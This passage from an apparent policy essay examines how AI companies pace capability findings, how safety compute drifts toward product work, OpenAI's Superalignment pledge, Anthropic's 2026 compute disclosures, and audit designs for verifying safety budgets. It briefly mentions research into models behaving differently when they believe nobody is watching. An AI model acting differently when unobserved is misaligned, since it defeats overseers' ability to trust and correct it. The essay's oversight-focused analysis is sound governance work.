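Using the method only in models for safety research resembles what Anthropic did with the first Claude. This restriction is practical for methods that change a model late in training, such as label correction, because the company can make a separate copy for its safety researchers. A change like gated attention has to be present from the start of training, so the company would need to train a second frontier model, and few companies would pay for one they never meant to sell. The company would also have to keep the safety copy off product work. If the copy wrote training data or code for the next commercial model, that model would benefit from the method without using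 it.

To check this, an outsider would need to compare the code and data behind each released model with a description of the method, and see who had used the safety copy. Embedded evaluators could do much of this. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. Anthropic also plans to keep central records of all its critical development activities, which would make the search easier. But METR's access is limited, so it might still miss a change to a model's architecture.

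Under the second rule, the company waits to use a method until its rivals have it, so the company would not be the one to move the frontier with that method. When it made the discovery, it could write a description of the method and publish the description's digital fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. Later, it would show evaluators the description and evidence that a rival was using the method, such as a paper or the weights of an open model. The evaluators could check that the description matched the fingerprint and that the evidence came before the company's own use.

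Under this rule, the company could keep waiting long after its reason to wait had gone, because a rival that keeps its methods secret may leave no evidence. The company could also satisfy the rule by leaking the method to a rival, so evaluators would have to check how the rival got it. If two careful companies both adopted the rule, each would wait for the other, which might be a good result until a third company used the method.

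A fixed delay is easier to check. The company estimates how far its use of the method would advance the frontier, and promises to wait at least that long after finishing the model before releasing it or using it for capability research. A leading company whose finding is worth two months of progress would wait two months, delaying the release in the example to 1 March. A company three months behind the leader would not have to wait, though it might choose a short delay to avoid putting pressure on the leader.

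Evaluators would need to know when the company finished the model, when it released it and how it used the model in between. The delay has to be counted from the date the model was finished, because a company could postpone a planned release on paper and then claim credit for keeping to the original date. The size of the gain is harder to verify. A company might claim that a method gained it two weeks when it really gained two months, so evaluators should see the comparison with a control model and be able to request a rerun. They should also see a list of the tests the company plans to run during the delay, since waiting alone doesn't make a model safer.

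Anthropic could record such a rule in its Risk Reports, because it promises to follow the safety measures they describe or to report noteworthy changes. If a Risk Report included the delay, evaluators could report a breach. The reports' outside reviewers can't publish confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but they can publish concerns about the company's conduct. They could therefore tell the public whether the company had kept its promise without revealing the method.

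For a company at or near the frontier, a fixed delay before using a finding looks like the best default, because the company gives up more by waiting when the finding is larger, and much of the checking only requires comparing dates. A company well behind the leader has less reason to wait, but it should have to show evaluators how it knows it is behind.

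## Checking whether safety compute is paying for capability work

Rules about individual findings don't control how a safety team uses its compute. A company could put every capability-relevant finding on hold and still use much of its safety compute on projects that a capability team would have chosen.

### How a safety budget drifts

Rewarding a safety team for findings that improve products can change what it studies, and so can clear scores and requests for help. Suppose some of its agents train automatic judges of computer code, because people will need help checking the work of stronger models. Others study how models behave when they think nobody is watching. The judges improve every week, while the second project has only an ambiguous result after three months, so the judge project gets more processors at the next budget meeting. The product team then asks for help adding the judges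 to its coding model. After a year, most of the safety team's processors are being used to improve the coding product.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, warn that a company can misclassify capability work in this way without explicit deception. Ren and colleagues describe a similar drift in academic research on corruption robustness, which is how well image classifiers cope with flaws such as blur and noise. Early researchers proposed measures that controlled for a model's general ability, but later work moved to tests on which a more capable model scores better anyway.

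### Three sources of safetywashing

Ren and colleagues, whose correlations showed that many safety benchmarks mostly track capability, also describe three processes that produce safetywashing.

They call the first "safety by association", the tendency to treat research as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it. The April label-correction method is a possible example. If a chatbot team had published it, most readers would probably have considered it ordinary reward modelling research.

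Public relations is another source. For example, a company might advertise a larger model's better score on avoiding common misconceptions as a safety achievement. Ren and colleagues think companies do this more when they face public pressure or regulatory scrutiny.

Researchers also adapt their descriptions to suit funders. Someone who wants to improve mathematical reasoning could apply to a safety fund and call the project research on supervising stronger models. One call for proposals tried to prevent this by excluding work that improves safety mainly by raising ordinary performance scores. A reader pointed out that the wording might still allow interpretability tools that help capability more than safety. In a company with a safety budget, a team that can't get processors from the capability budget may have the same incentive to describe its next job as safety work.

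### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of safety compute, but reportedly never delivered most of it. On 5 July 2023, the company announced a four-year project called Superalignment and said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date" (Laptop Mag, *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan*, 2024). One of the team's aims was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability.

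OpenAI dissolved the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never got close to the promised 20%. They said it received a much smaller amount through the company's normal quarterly budget, and that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for more between budget meetings. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The other sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

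The pledge was also too vague to check. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the final year. The total was unclear as well, though the pledge's phrase "secured to date" suggests a fixed amount based on what OpenAI had in July 2023. If the company's compute doubled every year, 20% of the first year's total would be only 2.5% of the fourth year's.

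Access to compute also depended on office politics. Kahn's sources said the team lost its only effective advocate when Ilya Sutskever, its other leader, stopped working at OpenAI after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. Five of them said the shortage then got worse, while another said it had existed from the start.

After the resignations, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company needed "harmony of safety and capabilities". They planned to shift emphasis from theoretical work for future models to testing models in development. That may be a good research strategy, but it makes a separate safety budget harder to define.

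### What Anthropic disclosed in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave the public some figures. During the week of 13–20 July, about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

News reports differ on what a second figure, 12%, measures. Mint presents it as the safety share of compute for AI-driven research. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* similarly reports that between 6% and 12% went to safety, depending on the type of research. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research used 12% of all research compute. In that case the figure would not measure safety work, so 6% is the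 better figure to use.

The figure covers a single week, which may be unrepresentative, since one large training run could lower the safety share considerably. It also leaves out the compute that serves customers, so it isn't comparable with a share of a company's total compute. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic considers its estimates conservative, and that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on compute. A company could therefore devote 6% of its compute and a much larger share of its researchers' time to safety.

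The same publication introduced the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's AI research Claude does. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July records and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff and AI systems carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. By August, Claude was leading 26% of the work under human supervision.

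That figure combines safety and capability work. If safety made up 6% of the tasks, the index would be 26% whether Claude led 27% of capability tasks and 10% of safety tasks, or 25% of capability tasks and 42% of safety tasks. The first case would suggest that automation was mostly speeding up capability work, and the second that safety was benefiting more. With 378 detailed categories, Anthropic could probably publish a separate figure for each.

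Anthropic has suggested that other companies publish similar measurements, but the industry has no standard method. In November, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) still proposed regular, audited disclosures as a first step, so they were evidently not yet normal practice.

### An audit in five steps

Dean and Larsen describe a process in which a company logs all its computing jobs, classifies them, publishes the totals every two weeks or so and has an outside auditor verify them. Their main aim is to limit capability research. Using the process to check a safety budget requires a few additions, mainly to the first and third steps below.

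1. **Label each job before it runs.** The job's owner records its purpose and who is likely to use the result. Any jobs that an agent starts get the same label unless someone changes it and gives a reason. Dean and Larsen's log would already record each research job's owner, code and data, and the further jobs and agents it starts.

2. **Sample the outputs.** An auditor picks safety projects at random, giving larger projects a proportionally greater chance of selection, and reads what they produced. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of about 30 such projects.

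3. **Trace results into product training.** Each commercial training run keeps a list of its methods and data sets, with the project that each one came from. Dean and Larsen's log would record whether a model's outputs feed into training, but it has no matching entry for a research result.

4. **Compare the use with the label.** If a project labelled safety mainly improved the coding product, the auditor counts it as capability work.

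5. **Publish the share with its uncertainty.** The company reports its original figure, the corrected one, a margin of error and any disagreements with the auditor.

Suppose the company labels 20% of its research compute as safety, and the auditor finds that 9 of the 30 sampled projects, or 30%, produced results used mainly for capability. The strict safety share is then 20% × 0.7 = 14%. But because the sample is small, the true proportion of such projects could be from about 15% to 48%, which puts the strict share between roughly 10% and 17%. A sample of 300 projects with the same result would narrow the range to about 13–15%.

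The strict share may also change after publication if a product team finds a use for a result, so the company should revise its old figures as well as publish new ones.

None of this catches jobs that never appear in the log, so Lifland says auditors have to check that the visible compute matches the company's claims and that none is hidden elsewhere. A company might, for example, do capability research with another developer's model. Dean and Larsen don't think their basic process could withstand a company determined to cheat, but they estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. That error could still matter a great deal when the reported safety share is only 6%.

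### Counting work that serves both aims

The auditor also needs a rule for projects that help both safety and capability. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capability as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather count some harmless work as capability research than let a company relabel its capability research as something else.

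This makes sense for a limit on capability research, but it is misleading for a safety budget. Suppose half of the compute labelled safety goes to work with no known capability use, 20% to work that helps safety and capability about equally, and 30% to work used mainly for capability.

| What counts as safety | Share of research compute |
|---|---|
| Everything labelled safety | 20% |
| Everything except work used mainly for capability | 14% |
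| The same, but with half credit for work that helps both | 12% |
| Only work with no known capability use | 10% |

All four figures describe the same company. Giving half credit is arbitrary because nobody can measure exactly how much of a project belongs to each aim. Publishing the three parts separately, as 10%, 4% and 6%, would be more informative because readers could apply their own rule.

Compute disclosures also need a separate line for monitoring, which may be valuable but doesn't produce alignment research. In a hypothetical disclosure by Dean and Larsen, 4% of all compute goes to research with minimal effects on capability, and another 4% runs classifiers that look for misuse by customers. A company that reported both as "safety" would make its research share look twice as large.

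Compute is also a poor measure of how much a finding matters. Westover and Sheffield treat projects that need little compute as negligible, which is reasonable if the aim is to slow AI progress by limiting compute. But the August methods took little compute to train, and a product team could benefit from one of them for years. The audit should therefore also count the safety findings used in product training, however little compute they took.

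### How quickly a share can fall

Drift can be too gradual to stand out at any single budget meeting. Suppose the full 20% of compute goes to safety-only work at first, and each quarter 10% of what remains shifts to capability work. The safety share falls to 18% after one quarter, 13.1% after a year and 8.6% after two years. If nobody changes the labels, the company will still report 20% as safety compute.

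An auditor who sampled 30 projects after the first quarter would expect about three to have shifted, and might take those for honest mistakes. By the end of the year, the auditor would expect about ten. The auditor should therefore compare each project with the purpose its owner wrote down at the start. If teams could rewrite their labels every quarter to match their current work, the auditor would see only the latest shift each time.

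### Reserved compute and earlier access

ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, wants companies to commit in advance to using 25% of their compute for safety once their models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scores 169 by ptd's account. ptd admits that 25% would not be enough at 205, but thinks companies might agree to it and that it would set a useful precedent.

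The 25% comes from nuclear power plants, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of the capital cost. One important weakness of the comparison is that safety research can make a model more capable, whereas a containment building doesn't make a reactor generate more electricity.

This difference also affects when a company should make the commitment. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out ways for a regulator to dictate how companies use their compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models the choice in more detail, with a company dividing its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, the company loses little by promising safety research a constant share before anyone knows how well the research will work, unless the research also advances capability. A likely reason is that extra safety compute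 would then also bring dangerous capabilities closer.

Gan also compares sources of the extra compute. Taking it from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged, while taking it from capability research delays them and gives safety researchers more time. If catastrophe has a 75% probability at full speed, taking compute from customers and spending it on safety early reduces the probability to 51%, and a starting probability of 25% falls to 14%. These results depend on assumptions about how much safety research achieves, so they are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting risk.

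Dean and Larsen would take compute from capability research instead. In their example, its share of all compute falls from 66% to 20%. Most of the difference goes to customers, whose share rises from 19% to 51%, while the share for research with minimal capability effects rises from 4% to 11%. A limit on capability research therefore wouldn't guarantee safety researchers much more compute unless it also set a minimum for safety. In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they think is probably too short to make AI safe.

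Another proposal is to give safety researchers each new model for a month before anyone uses it to improve capabilities. A month is long enough for about fifteen consecutive August-length searches if the agents and experiments are ready on the first day. Auditors would have to check that no capability job used the new model during that month. The company would also have to hold back any capability-relevant findings from the capability team, which could otherwise start the following month with a list of methods to try.

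### Whether companies would do it when it counts

Many safety plans assume that companies will assign large numbers of AI systems to alignment research once the systems are good enough. Sceptics point out that companies already employ thousands of capable human researchers and assign only a small minority to safety. They expect companies to divide AI labour the same way. A leading company will still have a rival a few months behind, so it can always say that moving AI labour to safety now would risk its lead.

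One answer is that the incentives will change as the danger grows. A company might reasonably think that today's models are safe enough to keep improving, but that systems as capable as its researchers will not be. But a promise to move compute to safety later is easy to make and hard to verify, and the Superalignment team's experience gives reason to doubt it. A company could make its promise more credible by starting to move compute before the danger becomes severe.

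Giving safety a constant share of compute might be enough. If AI systems multiply all research tenfold, a company that still gives safety 5% of its compute will do ten times as much safety research. Capability research also grows tenfold, so the balance improves only if automation helps safety more. Safety has the advantage that its experiments need less compute, but capability progress is easier to score. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so relying on a constant share would be risky.

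### When dual-purpose work is worth funding

A strict audit could also push a safety team towards worse projects. Suppose one project produces 10 units of safety and 1 of capability, while another uses the same compute and produces 1 unit of safety and no capability. The second looks better in an audit that counts only work with no capability gains. But if we subtract the same penalty k per unit of capability that we applied earlier to agents' scores, the first is worth 10 − k and the second is worth 1. The first is therefore better if k is less than 9, meaning that a unit of capability does less than nine times as much harm as a unit of safety does good.

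Research on supervising stronger models is a realistic example of work with both safety and commercial value, since better feedback makes a model less likely to learn the wrong goals and easier to sell. A company that cut this work to improve its audit figures could easily end up with less safety research and almost as much capability progress.

That is a good argument for doing the project, but the safety budget doesn't have to cover all of it. If the coding team adopts the automatic judges, it could use its own allocation to return half the compute spent developing them. For a project that used 100,000 processor-hours, the safety team would get back 50,000, enough to continue studying how models behave when nothing indicates that they are being monitored.
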